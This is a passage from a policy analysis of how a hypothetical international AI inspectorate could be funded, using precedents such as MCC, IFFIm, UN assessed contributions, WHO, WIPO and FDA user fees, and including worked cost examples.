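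The share already spent does not explain which compacts the board ended. By September 2025 MCC had spent about 6 percent of Lesotho's compact and 4 percent of Malawi's, which the board ended, and 5 percent of Kosovo's and 2 percent of Indonesia's, which it kept. MCC attributes the Lesotho decision to too little money and time to irrigate the planned 4,000 acres. In Malawi, road costs had risen well above estimates made during the pandemic. Those reasons are plausible, and they point to a weakness of fixed advance funding, which protects a project from annual votes but not from rising prices. But the board had also added "America First" criteria that are not in the statute and have no published scoring method, so outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

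Unspent money was vulnerable too. MCC carried $2.74 billion into fiscal year 2026, according to OpenOMB's *Millennium Challenge Corporation*, which reproduces the White House budget office's instructions. The budget office let MCC obligate compact money for a list of named programmes. For the others, it allowed only uses such as closing costs and salaries. Congress then cancelled $661 million of earlier funding in the 2026 spending law. Since 2023, Congress had taken back a third of what it had appropriated to MCC over the same years.

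The board may soon be unable to make decisions. Three of its four private seats are vacant, and unless Congress acts, the remaining private member must step down in December 2026, which would leave the board without a quorum. An AI body that depended on a committee to release each tranche of its funding could lose that funding in the same way if no one filled the committee's seats.

### How IFFIm turns long pledges into early cash

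The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm) avoids repeated votes by borrowing. Governments sign legally binding pledges to pay it fixed sums over many years, in some cases 23. IFFIm sells bonds backed by those pledges and passes the proceeds to Gavi, the vaccine alliance. It then uses the governments' instalments to pay interest and repay the bonds.

The facility has raised more than $11.3 billion since 2006, according to IFFIm's *Previous issuances*. Gavi says it received $6.2 billion over the first 18 years, a sixth of its budget. IFFIm also uses new bonds to repay old ones, so the difference between the two figures does not measure the cost of borrowing. In IFFIm's first five years, the borrowing nearly doubled Gavi's funds, which let Gavi buy vaccines long before the donors' payments were due.

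Interest is the main cost. The Pharma Letter's *UK-led vaccine bond scheme passes $10 billion milestone* (2025) reported that IFFIm borrowed £300 million for three years at 4.25 percent in June 2025. The interest comes to £12.75 million a year, or about £38 million over the three years. IFFIm must also keep enough cash to cover 12 months of interest and repayments, so it cannot pass on everything it borrows. Its interest rate depends on its credit rating, which depends on the governments behind it. The World Bank's *IFFIm Q3 CY25 Quarterly Report* (2025) shows that two of the three main rating agencies gave IFFIm the same rating as Britain, one of its largest donors.

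If the AI body borrowed its $450 million at the start of year 3, also at 4.25 percent, and its backers repaid the debt in 15 equal yearly payments, they would pay about $41 million a year and $618 million in all, including $168 million in interest. Borrowing in stages would reduce the total somewhat. The backers would still be paying for the first AI chips a decade after the chips became obsolete. Borrowing would only bring income forward, so from year 6 they would also need to find $150 million a year to run the body.

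Milestones make borrowing harder. If governments could stop paying when the body missed a target, investors would demand a higher interest rate or refuse to lend. The governments would have to make unconditional pledges to a separate facility, which would hold the cash and release it to the body in stages. If the body failed, the governments would still owe the bondholders, though the facility could repay part of the debt with any cash it had left.

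### Spending ahead, repeal and withholding

The Antideficiency Act forbids US agencies to commit money before Congress has appropriated it, so American officials cannot promise the second phase and find the money later. Officials who knowingly break the law face criminal penalties. A president who pledged $450 million without an appropriation would have to make the pledge conditional on Congress appropriating the money. The Act would also make it hard for the United States to sign the kind of 20-year pledge that supports IFFIm's bonds.

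A later Congress can cancel money that an earlier one approved. In July 2025 Congress passed the Rescissions Act, which cancelled about $9 billion at the president's request, including about $7.9 billion for diplomacy and foreign aid. The Act also cancelled both years of advance funding for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which began to close within weeks. The Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 votes to advance an ordinary spending bill but can pass a rescission request by a simple majority, so one party can cancel funding that needed broader support to pass.

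Congress can cancel fee income as well. The 2026 spending law took $900 million from the account that holds passport and visa fees, and the White House has proposed cancelling another $500 million in 2027.

The president can also withhold money that Congress has not cancelled, which is known as impoundment. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 allows the president to ask Congress to cancel funding (a rescission) and to hold the money for up to 45 days while Congress decides. In late August 2025 Trump asked to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid. The money would expire at the end of the fiscal year on 30 September, before the 45 days were up, so the cancellation could take effect without Congress's agreement. CBS News reported that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, considers this tactic, called a pocket rescission, illegal.

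Aid groups sued, and a federal judge ordered the administration to release the money. On 26 September the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to let the government keep withholding $4 billion. The majority found that the government had shown enough "at this early stage" to suggest that the 1974 Act barred the groups' lawsuit, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court allows Trump to withhold $4B in foreign aid*. It also gave more weight to the government's claim of harm to its foreign policy than to the groups' losses. Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that the Court had acted with "no oral argument, and no opportunity to deliberate in conference", as OPB's *Supreme Court allows Trump to withhold $4 billion in foreign aid* (2025) reported. The case did not cover the other $900 million in the request, which was for the United Nations and other organisations, according to Roll Call's *Supreme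 Court for now allows US to hold funds* (2025).

The order was not a final ruling, and a year later the Court had not decided whether a pocket rescission is legal. By July 2026 it had dealt with only three of the more than 160 lawsuits over the administration's control of spending, all through emergency orders, according to The Regulatory Review's *Federal Spending Will Be the Next Big Separation-of-Powers Fight* (2026). Trump used the tactic again on 25 September 2026, on about $810 million. Republican leaders had earlier rejected a proposal to ban such requests in the last three months of a fiscal year, according to The UnPopulist's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services* (2026). For an international body, the worst part of the 2025 order is the doubt about who can sue. The 1974 Act gives that right to the head of the GAO, but the body would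 have no say in whether the GAO sued.

A president can also leave the organisation. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, 31 of them part of the UN system. For the UN bodies, this meant ending participation or funding as far as the law allowed. The list included the IPCC, the climate panel, but not the weapons inspectorates, the IAEA and the OPCW. An AI inspectorate might have been spared for the same reasons, although Trump's rejection of international AI governance makes that doubtful.

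Congress only partly followed the president. For 2026 the administration requested $264 million for dues to international organisations, with nothing for the UN's regular budget. Congress provided $1.39 billion. USGLC, a coalition that campaigns for spending on diplomacy and aid, expected this to cover all treaty dues except those of organisations the United States had already left. The withdrawals therefore did more damage to funding than the budget request did.

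### The $450 million second phase

If Congress had promised the whole $450 million, and the body had passed its year-2 milestone in August 2025 under a president who wanted to stop it, whether the money was safe would have depended on where it was held.

| Arrangement | Pocket rescission | Cancellation by Congress | Refusal to pay, or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-year money in the US Treasury | Safe, because it does not expire | Exposed; a one-third loss, as at MCC, would take $150 million | Exposed |
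| Advance appropriations of $150 million a year | Exposed as each year's money nears expiry | Exposed, as in public broadcasting | Exposed |
| Transfers from other accounts and loans of staff | Exposed if the source account expires | Exposed | Exposed, since officials can decline to act |
| Fees held by a US agency | Safe if the money does not expire | Exposed, like passport and visa fees | Exposed |
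| Cash already paid to an outside trustee | Safe | Safe | Safe if the certifier is outside the US government |
| Bonds already sold against other states' pledges | Safe | Safe | Safe |

No-year money is clearly better than an annual or advance appropriation, because it prevents a pocket rescission and allows for late milestones. But it would not have been enough. The president could have left the body and then asked Congress to cancel the balance, and the MCC case suggests that Congress would have agreed to cancel at least part of it. Signing a binding agreement for the full sum would have helped against Congress, which normally cancels only money that an agency has not yet obligated, but it would not have stopped the administration from ending the agreement, as MCC's board did in Lesotho and Malawi.

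Payment to a trustee would have worked best. Congress would appropriate the $450 million at the start and instruct the Treasury to transfer it immediately to an account at, for example, the World Bank. The trustee would release the money when an independent certifier confirmed the milestone and return it if the body failed, so the founders would keep the main saving from staging. A new president could not access the money. The IAEA fuel bank also collected its money in advance. US agencies normally pay grant recipients only shortly before they need the money, so the law would have to authorise the early transfer explicitly. If the Treasury borrowed the $450 million at 4 percent, two years of waiting would cost $36 million in interest, though the trustee could earn much of that back by investing the money.

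This arrangement would be harder to pass because legislators could not change their minds for any reason other than the milestone, even in a war or a recession, and some would refuse to vote for the money on those terms. One compromise would place only the $150 million for equipment with the trustee and leave the running costs in a no-year account. The body could then finish its test facility whatever happened in Washington, but might not be able to staff it.

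Fees could not have filled the gap in this phase. The body would have to pay for its secure facility before it could charge for many reviews or inspections. A compulsory levy could start earlier, but an international body cannot tax American companies without an American law, and Congress could repeal that law too.

The number of payers matters as much as the legal device. If the United States had promised 22 percent of the second phase's funding, the same as its share of the UN's regular budget, its departure would have cost the body $99 million. The remaining $351 million would still have paid for all the equipment and two of the three years of running costs.

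## Contributions from member states

From year 6, the hypothetical body needs $150 million a year and has no start-up money left. It could raise this through assessed contributions, the main income of the IAEA and the OPCW. Members first approve a budget, then a formula sets each state's percentage and the secretariat bills the governments. Most governments need an appropriation before they can pay, so a treaty obligation to pay doesn't guarantee that the money will be in the national budget.

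### The United Nations scale

The best-known formula for dividing costs among member states is the UN's, which the General Assembly reviews every three years. The Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets the rates for 2025 to 2027.

The calculation starts with gross national income, averaged over periods of three and six years so that one boom or slump doesn't distort the bill. It then deducts an allowance for foreign debt. A state whose income per head is below the world average gets a discount equal to 80 percent of the percentage gap. For example, if its income per head is half the average, the formula excludes 40 percent of its income. States above the average make up the difference. Every state pays at least 0.001 percent of the budget, the least developed countries pay at most 0.01 percent each, and no state pays more than 22 percent. Only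 the United States pays the maximum, but China is close.

Applied to the invented body's $150 million, the scale would produce these yearly bills:

| Member | UN rate | If all UN members join | Without the United States | Without the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | $33.0 million | – | – |
| China | 20.004% | $30.0 million | $33.0 million | – |
| Japan | 6.930% | $10.4 million | $14.0 million | $17.9 million |
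| Germany | 5.692% | $8.5 million | $11.5 million | $14.7 million |
| United Kingdom | 3.991% | $6.0 million | $8.1 million | $10.3 million |
| India | 1.106% | $1.7 million | $2.2 million | $2.9 million |
| Norway | 0.653% | $1.0 million | $1.3 million | $1.7 million |

In the last two columns, the 22 percent ceiling still applies, and the remaining members cover the missing money in proportion to their rates. The Convention on Biological Diversity (2025), a treaty the United States has never ratified, adapts the UN scale in much the same way. Afghanistan's rate, for example, rises from 0.005 percent at the UN to 0.007 percent under the convention.

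None of these bills would strain a large economy. If the United States and China both stayed out, Germany would owe less than $15 million a year. So a small inspectorate could survive on assessed contributions without them, provided that most other big economies joined and paid. Finland and Norway, which launched the September call, together account for only about 1 percent of the UN scale.

### Formulas tied to the subject

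Some organisations base each state's contribution on its stake in their work instead of its income. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which regulates shipping, charges by the tonnage of each member's fleet, so Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which both pay the UN's minimum rate, are among its largest contributors. They can afford this because foreign shipowners pay to register vessels under their flags. A state that hosts many AI data centres could similarly pass its bill on to their operators.

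The World Trade Organization bases contributions on each member's share of international trade, so trading hubs such as Singapore pay a larger share there than at the UN. Curl thinks both formulas give members a fair reason to pay, because those who benefit most contribute most. For an AI research organisation, he suggests counting each member's researchers or their papers. If CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, set contributions by staff numbers, Italy would pay more than Germany despite its smaller economy, because Italy supplies 16.1 percent of the personnel and Germany 9.3 percent. To stop members from gaming the count, he would cap contributions and require hiring on merit.

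The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, lets each member choose how many units of contribution to pay. Governments are less likely to dispute a bill they have set themselves. But a state can also choose fewer units when money is short, so the ITU's income depends partly on goodwill and on states' concern about what other governments will think. A new inspectorate would find it hard to plan a budget on that basis.

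### A worked example for three members

Suppose the body has only three member states. State A has a national income of $12 trillion, 200 million people and 75 percent of the group's AI computing capacity. State B has $6 trillion, 200 million people and 5 percent of that capacity. State C has $2 trillion, 400 million people and 20 percent of that capacity. None has foreign debt.

The average income per head is $25,000. A and B are above it, so they get no discount. C's is $5,000, which is 80 percent below the average, so the UN formula deducts 64 percent of its income. That reduces C's share of the budget from 10 to 3.6 percent. A and B pay the other 96.4 percent, split two to one in line with their incomes.

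Under a computing formula, each state pays a share of the budget equal to its share of the members' total computing capacity. With three members, a 22 percent ceiling on each contribution would cover at most 66 percent of the budget, so the example uses a 50 percent ceiling.

| State | Income formula | Computing formula | Income formula, 50% ceiling | Computing formula, 50% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
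| A | $96.4 million | $112.5 million | $75.0 million | $75.0 million |
| B | $48.2 million | $7.5 million | $67.4 million | $15.0 million |
| C | $5.4 million | $30.0 million | $7.6 million | $60.0 million |

B, a rich state with few data centres, gains most from the computing formula. Without a ceiling, it saves about $41 million a year, while C pays $25 million more and A pays $16 million more. With the ceiling, A pays the same under both formulas and has no financial reason to prefer either. C's bill rises to eight times what it would pay under the income formula, because C is the only other state with much computing and so covers most of the amount above A's ceiling. The members could protect C by applying the low-income discount to the computing formula as well.

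The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts the United States' share of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers at 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. If contributions were based on computing power and subject to the UN's ceiling, each would pay 22 percent of a $150 million budget, or $33 million. All other states together would pay $84 million, compared with $87 million on the ordinary UN scale. They would save only $3 million in total, although the formula would shift costs among them from states without data centres to states with them.

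A 40 percent ceiling would make a real difference. The United States would pay $60 million, China $54 million and everyone else $36 million.

### Who gains leverage

A formula that based contributions on computing power would give the states with the most to inspect the greatest power to cut off the body's funding. Without a cap on contributions, the United States would provide $112.5 million of the $150 million and could close the body by not paying.

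Supporters of such a formula can answer that a ceiling limits the damage and that each member has one vote however much it pays. A 22 percent ceiling does cut the possible loss from one state to $33 million, but it also removes nearly all of the saving for the rest of the world. Members therefore cannot use one formula both to charge the AI powers much more and to depend on them no more than the UN does.

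The voting rule offers less protection. A budget vote in the UN General Assembly requires a two-thirds majority, with one vote per country, but the Assembly nearly always decides by consensus (Onmanorama, 2026). The 129 members with the lowest assessment rates make up two-thirds of the UN and together pay about 1.7 percent of its regular budget. Large contributors are unlikely to accept spending decisions from a majority that pays so little, and the habit of consensus gives them an informal veto. Even if equal voting stopped a large contributor from choosing which laboratories the inspectors visit, that country could still withhold its payments.

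Chips would also be harder to count than ships, which appear in public registers, because an AI inspectorate would probably depend on states to declare them. If each declared chip raised a state's bill, governments would have a reason to hide some from the inspectorate, which needs an accurate count. Members would also have to decide who pays for an American company's data centre in another country, and to update the figures far more often than every three years. The income formula avoids these problems and would raise almost the same amount from the two AI powers under a 22 percent ceiling, so it is the better choice for a new body.

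### When members do not pay

The UN's finances in 2025 and 2026 show how much members can leave unpaid despite a legal obligation to pay. In October 2026 members owed $1.46 billion to the regular budget and $4.1 billion for peacekeeping, according to *India flags UN financial crisis as budget arrears hit $1.46 billion* (Bhardwaj, 2026). The regular budget arrears equalled 42 percent of that year's budget. *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported that India called the peacekeeping position "more worrisome".

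The UN had already cut its regular budget from $3.72 billion in 2025, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, to $3.45 billion in 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed reducing resources by 15 percent and posts by nearly 19 percent. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, notes that the UN abolished about 2,900 posts on 1 January and that the General Assembly cut the peacekeeping budget by 10 percent in July. But cuts do not make members pay on time, and the arrears on the regular budget were more than five times the sum saved by shrinking it.

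The United States and China together owe 42 percent of the UN's annual regular budget. On 1 July the UN's budget chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, warned that a late payment by either could cause the organisation to collapse in September. Even if both paid on time, the UN would nearly run out of money by the end of December, according to *ООН рискует к осени остаться без денег* (2026), a Russian report from Внешнеэкономические связи that cites the news agency RIA Novosti.

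One of the UN's own rules made the shortage worse. The organisation had to return unspent funds to its members even if the members had never paid them in. Suppose members owed $100 million but paid $80 million, and the UN spent all $80 million. The accounts would show $20 million unspent, and the UN would have to credit that amount to members, which would reduce the next year's income. The General Assembly overhauled the rule on 30 June 2026, as Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026) reported. A new AI body should return surpluses only from cash it holds.

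The hypothetical body would also need a reserve from its first year. If its arrears matched the UN's, at 42 percent of a year's budget, it would be short $63 million, or five months' running costs. A three-month reserve of $37.5 million would cover the United States' share under the UN formula if it went unpaid for one year, but not for two.

### The World Health Organization after the US withdrawal

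The World Health Organization (WHO) was even more exposed because voluntary contributions provided over 75 percent of its budget, according to Curl (2024). The United States was its largest assessed contributor and one of its largest voluntary donors, so WHO stood to lose both kinds of funding when the country decided to leave.

WHO's members had started to address the problem before that. In 2022 they agreed to raise assessed contributions in steps, from about 16 percent of the budget in 2020–21 to half of the 2022–23 base budget by 2030–31 at the latest. In May 2025 they approved a second increase of 20 percent and a 2026–27 budget of $4.2 billion, 21 percent less than the $5.3 billion first proposed. WHO then planned to cut almost a quarter of its workforce. The American withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

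The assessed share of an organisation's income can rise without any increase in dues. If an organisation receives $40 million in assessed contributions and $60 million in gifts, the assessed share is 40 percent. If donors then withdraw $20 million, the share rises to 50 percent, although members pay the same dues. WHO's target avoids this problem because its members set it against the fixed 2022–23 base budget, so only higher dues can bring the organisation closer to it. The smaller budget for 2026–27 raises the share of current spending that dues cover, but does not bring WHO closer to its target. The plan would have been easier to carry out if the United States had remained a member, since each 20 percent rise in dues would also have applied to the largest payer.

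After relying on voluntary contributions for decades, WHO is trying to replace them with dues while its members' own budgets are tight. If the founders of an AI body wrote adequate dues into its treaty, they would not need to ask for large increases later, though fewer states might sign.

### Penalties and their limits

Most organisations punish non-payment by withdrawing a privilege. The UN suspended Lebanon's vote in 2023, and the ITU stops giving technical assistance, according to Curl. He would combine penalties with flexibility for members in real difficulty. During Greece's debt crisis in 2011, CERN suspended the country's fees under a new payment plan, so Greece could remain a member and keep funding its own research institutes. The UN also encourages members in arrears to propose multi-year payment plans.

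These penalties work best on states that want to keep the privilege and can pay. They are much weaker against large contributors. Under the UN's two-year rule, a member can keep its General Assembly vote indefinitely by keeping its arrears just below two years' dues. For the United States in the hypothetical body, that limit would be $66 million, or 44 percent of annual spending. The UN rule also does not affect a permanent member's veto in the Security Council.

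The threat of the penalty helped produce the first Helms-Biden payment in 1999, but most of that law's money arrived much later. This suggests that the penalty can secure the minimum payment needed to avoid it, but little more.

Choosing a penalty for non-payment is especially awkward for an inspectorate. Curl lists access to model evaluations, scientific reports and political meetings among the benefits that an AI organisation could suspend. A state that resents inspections might welcome this, and suspending its membership could leave the body knowing less about the most advanced models. Inspections would have to continue however much the state owed. Suspending benefits that the state values would make more sense, such as seats on committees that write the standards or access to other members' incident reports. Some governments would still choose not to pay, because keeping the money and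 stopping the body's work mattered more to them than those benefits.

### Voluntary and earmarked money

States can also make voluntary contributions beyond what they owe. These made up 95 percent of the 2024 budget of the International Organization for Migration, which assists migrants and displaced people. The IPCC, the climate science panel, also depends on them. It wrote to its member countries in July 2025 to ask for larger contributions, and according to an IPCC document on its finances, it has cut staff travel and frozen a vacant junior post. An organisation that writes reports can get through a year of low funding this way, but an inspectorate that left posts empty might have to postpone inspections.

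Voluntary contributions let a government send money without waiting for every member to agree on a larger budget. They also let it pay for work that other members oppose. They suit one-off studies or training for inspectors from poorer countries, but they are riskier when they pay for permanent staff.

Donors often earmark their money as well, which further limits how the body can spend it. If the hypothetical body had WHO's funding mix and donors earmarked all their gifts, it could freely allocate only about $37.5 million of its $150 million. It might have plenty of money to test models' knowledge of biology but none to investigate a serious incident at a data centre. A donor government could also pay for tests of foreign companies' models and leave tests of its own companies' models to the general budget.

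Curl identifies two drawbacks of earmarking. Staff spend more time raising money, looking after donors and reporting to each of them. Donors can also get around an organisation's formal decisions, for instance by forbidding the use of their money in countries they have sanctioned.

In *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (2023), Mirko Heinzel, Ben Cormier and Bernhard Reinsberg statistically compared World Bank projects with different shares of earmarked money, then looked for the same pattern at other development organisations. Projects with more earmarked money tended to cost more to supervise and to perform worse in evaluations. The researchers attribute this to the extra reporting that donors require.

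The comparison is observational, and donors may earmark money for projects that are harder from the start, which statistical controls can only partly correct for. Building a road or a clinic also differs from inspecting a data centre. But the proposed cause, having to report separately to each donor, would apply to an AI body as much as to a development bank, and any time inspectors spent on these reports would be lost to inspections. A donor that wants good results should therefore prefer to give without restrictions, even though it loses some control.

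### The proposed UN fund for AI capacity

The UN's largest AI funding proposal relies on voluntary contributions. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report by the Secretary-General, describes a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. The fund would help countries with almost no AI capacity acquire basic computing power, data, skills and a national strategy over two to four years. It would not carry out inspections, but it could help poorer states send qualified people to an oversight body and understand the results.

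Governments and charitable foundations would provide the core funding. The report also suggests that large technology platforms donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of relevant transactions. At those rates, raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion to $10 trillion in transactions. The report cites as a precedent a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year, for Unitaid, which pays for health programmes. Governments made that charge compulsory for passengers, so a donation that any platform could stop would probably be less reliable.

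Other suggestions include contributions from cryptocurrency exchanges, joint financing with development banks, and bonds modelled on IFFIm's. Creditor countries could also cancel a poor country's debt if the country spent the same amount on AI capacity. This might help the country, but it would bring the fund no cash.

The fund would pay out some grants in stages, as recipients met agreed targets. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and recipients would guide its operations, and independent experts would assess proposals. The report also calls for the fund to have an exit strategy and close once it has met its goals. Planned closure suits a capacity-building programme better than an inspectorate.

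Guterres called for a $3 billion fund at the AI summit in India in February 2026 (Global Issues, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). He announced the fund again in July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026). An announcement does not oblige any state to pay. Even the lower figure of $1 billion would cover the invented body's running costs for more than six years, so the fund and the body could compete for the same donors.

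### How the UN's scientific panel pays its way

The UN already has one AI body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 experts assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but they do not set standards or carry out inspections. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gave the panel no new funding from assessed contributions. It asked the Secretary-General to provide support "within existing resources" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public.

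In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a journalist asked Guterres how an organisation that expected to run out of money in July could support a new panel. He replied that a purpose of global interest would attract funding, and that member states would pay their dues and change the financial rules. They changed the rules, but the unpaid dues remained. The UN's digital technology office, the ITU and UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency) agreed to supply staff.

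The UN Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report in July. In the report, the panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, and acknowledges that it could not have done its work without their money and in-kind contributions. Its secretariat lists two people under "Fundraising & Logistics". Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that the report gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate cash from in-kind support, so outsiders cannot tell what the panel costs or how much it depends on any one donor. They recommend pooled contributions, so that no government's money is tied to a particular piece of work.

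The arrangement got the panel started quickly, and a group that meets mostly online can manage with borrowed staff. Its future is less certain, because the General Assembly may reconsider its terms during the session that begins in September 2027. An inspectorate would need far more money, at $150 million a year, which equals 4.3 percent of the UN's regular budget for 2026. Member states did not vote any extra money even for the 40-person panel.

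## Fees for model reviews, inspections and other services

An AI oversight body could cover part of its costs by charging fees to the companies it examines. To estimate the revenue, Curl counted about 45 companies with the resources to build their own foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and assumed that each would pay about $200,000 a year for an audit. The total is $9 million a year (he rounds it to $10 million), or about 6 percent of the hypothetical body's permanent annual budget of $150 million.

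Curl thinks the companies could afford much more, since the average listed American company spends $2.2 million complying with one financial reporting law. But his estimate depends on member states passing laws that require leading AI companies to have the audits.

Some international organisations already get more than 6 percent of their income from sales and fees. The International Organization for Standardization got nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on the sale of standards, and the International Telecommunication Union got 20.9 percent of its 2024 budget from activities such as selling publications and charging for radio filings.

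### Setting the price

Curl's $200,000 is a rough guide to what companies pay for audits. A body that wanted to recover its own costs would start with what it spends:

fee = direct cost of one review + (overheads charged to reviews ÷ expected number of paying reviews)

Direct costs, such as hired computing time and outside specialists, arise only when someone requests a review. Overheads continue regardless, and for an AI body they would include the secure facility, its guards and most permanent staff.

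Suppose the invented body wants $25 million a year from fees, a sixth of its budget. It expects 25 reviews a year, each with direct costs of $400,000, and charges $15 million of its overheads to them. The overheads add $600,000 to each review, so the fee is $1 million. If developers then submit half as many models, the body's income falls faster than its costs:

| | 25 reviews | Half as many |
|---|---|---|
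| Income at $1 million a review | $25 million | $12.5 million |
| Direct costs | $10 million | $5 million |
| Overheads | $15 million | $15 million |
| Shortfall | None | $7.5 million |
| Fee needed to break even | $1 million | $1.6 million |

The shortfall is 5 percent of the whole budget, and a reserve could cover it for a few years. The higher fee is the bigger problem because, if developers can choose whether to submit a model, some will drop out at $1.6 million and the fee will have to rise again for the rest.

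Discounts for small firms also raise the price for everyone else. If five of the 25 reviews were free, the other 20 developers would have to pay $1.25 million each. A partial discount would add less to their fees. In the US, small companies pay a quarter of the full fee for a medical device review, $159,183 instead of $636,732, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. With the same discount, five small AI developers would pay about $294,000 each and the other 20 about $1.18 million. Member states could cover the difference from their dues, but they would then be subsidising AI companies.

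### Patent fees at WIPO

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in Geneva, gets almost all its income from fees. It administers the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets an inventor file one application and keep the option of seeking patents in about 150 countries. WIPO's income for 2024 and 2025 totaled 976.4 million Swiss francs, with 95 percent coming from fees and 76 percent from the patent treaty alone (WIPO, 2026). Member states' contributions provided less than 4 percent. For 2026 and 2027, WIPO's *Results, Budget, Risk and Performance* forecasts income of 945 million francs and spending of about 885 million.

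This income has been steady because WIPO has many customers and they want what it sells. Inventors filed 549,813 international applications over the two years, so the loss of any one company would hardly matter. Applications were 6.9 percent below forecast, which WIPO attributes to high interest rates and trade uncertainty, but patent fee income came within 0.2 percent of its target because WIPO took in about 1,350 francs per application rather than the 1,260 its budget had implied. WIPO also had net assets of 884 million francs at the end of 2025, slightly more than it had spent in two years.

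Under Article 57 of WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT)*, fees should normally cover the costs of running the treaty, and member states must contribute if there is a deficit. An AI treaty could copy this rule so that a year with few reviews would not immediately lead to job cuts.

The same governments decide what WIPO may charge, and they have used that power to benefit their own companies. When WIPO was short of money in 2004, it proposed raising the international filing fee to 1,570 francs. According to Intellectual Property Watch's *WIPO Proposal for PCT Fee Increase Rejected* (2004), Japan wanted WIPO to persuade users first, and the United States refused any increase, objecting that patent fees had grown from 60 to 80 percent of the budget in ten years. Three years later WIPO had a surplus, and the United States proposed cutting fees by 15 percent, which WIPO said would reduce its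 income in proportion.

Part of the disagreement is over what the fees pay for. WIPO spent 168 million francs on development work in 2024 and 2025, more than a fifth of its total spending, and patent applicants provided most of the money. Frontier developers would probably object too if review fees paid for training inspectors in poorer countries.

### Drug review fees in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has far fewer customers than WIPO, so its position is closer to that of an AI body. Since 1992, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act has let it charge companies that apply to sell new medicines. An application that includes clinical data costs $4,600,753 in fiscal year 2027, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*.

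The FDA bases that price on a total that Congress has written into law, adjusted for inflation, staffing and workload, rather than on the cost of a single review. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) shows the calculation for the previous year. The adjusted total was $1.556 billion, and by law a fifth of it, or $311.2 million, had to come from application fees. The FDA divided this by 66.469, the average yearly number of paying applications over ten years, with those that needed no clinical data counted as half. The result was $4,682,003. The other four-fifths came from a yearly fee of $442,213 on each of about 2,815 medicines already approved.

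Yearly fees help keep the FDA's income steady when the number of applications changes. Fee-paying applications fell 43 percent, from about 79 in 2021 to 45 in 2022. In 2024, application fees raised 25 percent less than planned, but yearly fees raised 6 percent more, so total income was only 0.12 percent short, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*. If the FDA had relied on application fees alone, a 25 percent shortfall would have cost it about $350 million. The law also requires the FDA to keep a reserve of 10 to 14 weeks' costs and to raise or lower its fees to stay within that range.

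If the invented body split its $25 million in the same way, developers would pay $200,000 for each of the 25 reviews and $500,000 a year for each approved model in use, assuming there were 40. Halving the number of reviews would then reduce the body's income by $2.5 million instead of $12.5 million, provided the 40 models stayed in use. But developers replace AI models much faster than drug companies replace medicines, so the yearly fees would be less reliable than the FDA's. A yearly charge also closely resembles a levy on the industry.

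Fee forecasts can go wrong even at an agency with three decades of records. For two years, the FDA forgot to subtract refunded applications from its averages, so it expected too many payers and set the fee too low. Citeline's *How Math Errors May Have Cost US FDA Millions In PDUFA Fees* reports that the mistake may have cost the agency millions of dollars. A new AI body would have no ten-year average on which to base its forecasts.

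Exemptions are also common. In 2022 companies paid no fee for the equivalent of 75.5 full applications, mostly because they were for rare diseases, and paid for 45. The FDA pools the fees, so companies that pay help to fund reviews of exempt products and of changes to existing medicines, which need no new application fee. The FDA's main drug centre handled 2,463 manufacturing changes in 2024, compared with 115 original applications. AI developers update their models often, so a review fee would have to cover later checks, or the body would have to charge for each update and argue with developers about which ones counted.

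The FDA still depends on Congress, even though fees paid 77 percent of the cost of its drug reviews in 2025. It may collect the fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of ordinary public money on reviews, which was $288 million that year. Congress must also approve the fee income annually. The agency still holds $79 million in fees collected before 2010 that it cannot spend, because its fee income exceeded the amount Congress had approved.

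The law expires every five years. The current version runs out in September 2027, and the FDA cannot charge new fees after that unless Congress renews it. After the November 2026 midterm elections, an FDA official said the results would probably not affect renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. The reserve at the end of fiscal year 2025 would have lasted about 11.5 weeks.

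Before each renewal of the law, the FDA negotiates with the companies that pay the fees. FDA's *PDUFA VIII*, a page about the next version of the law, lists more than 50 meetings with industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, and three with patient groups and other outsiders. People from Vertex, Eli Lilly and Bayer were among those representing industry in the finance talks, where they discussed how to set the base revenue for 2028, according to FDA minutes. At a later meeting, patient and consumer groups complained that the deal had no measures of public health results and that its emphasis on speed might overshadow safety (FDA, 2026).

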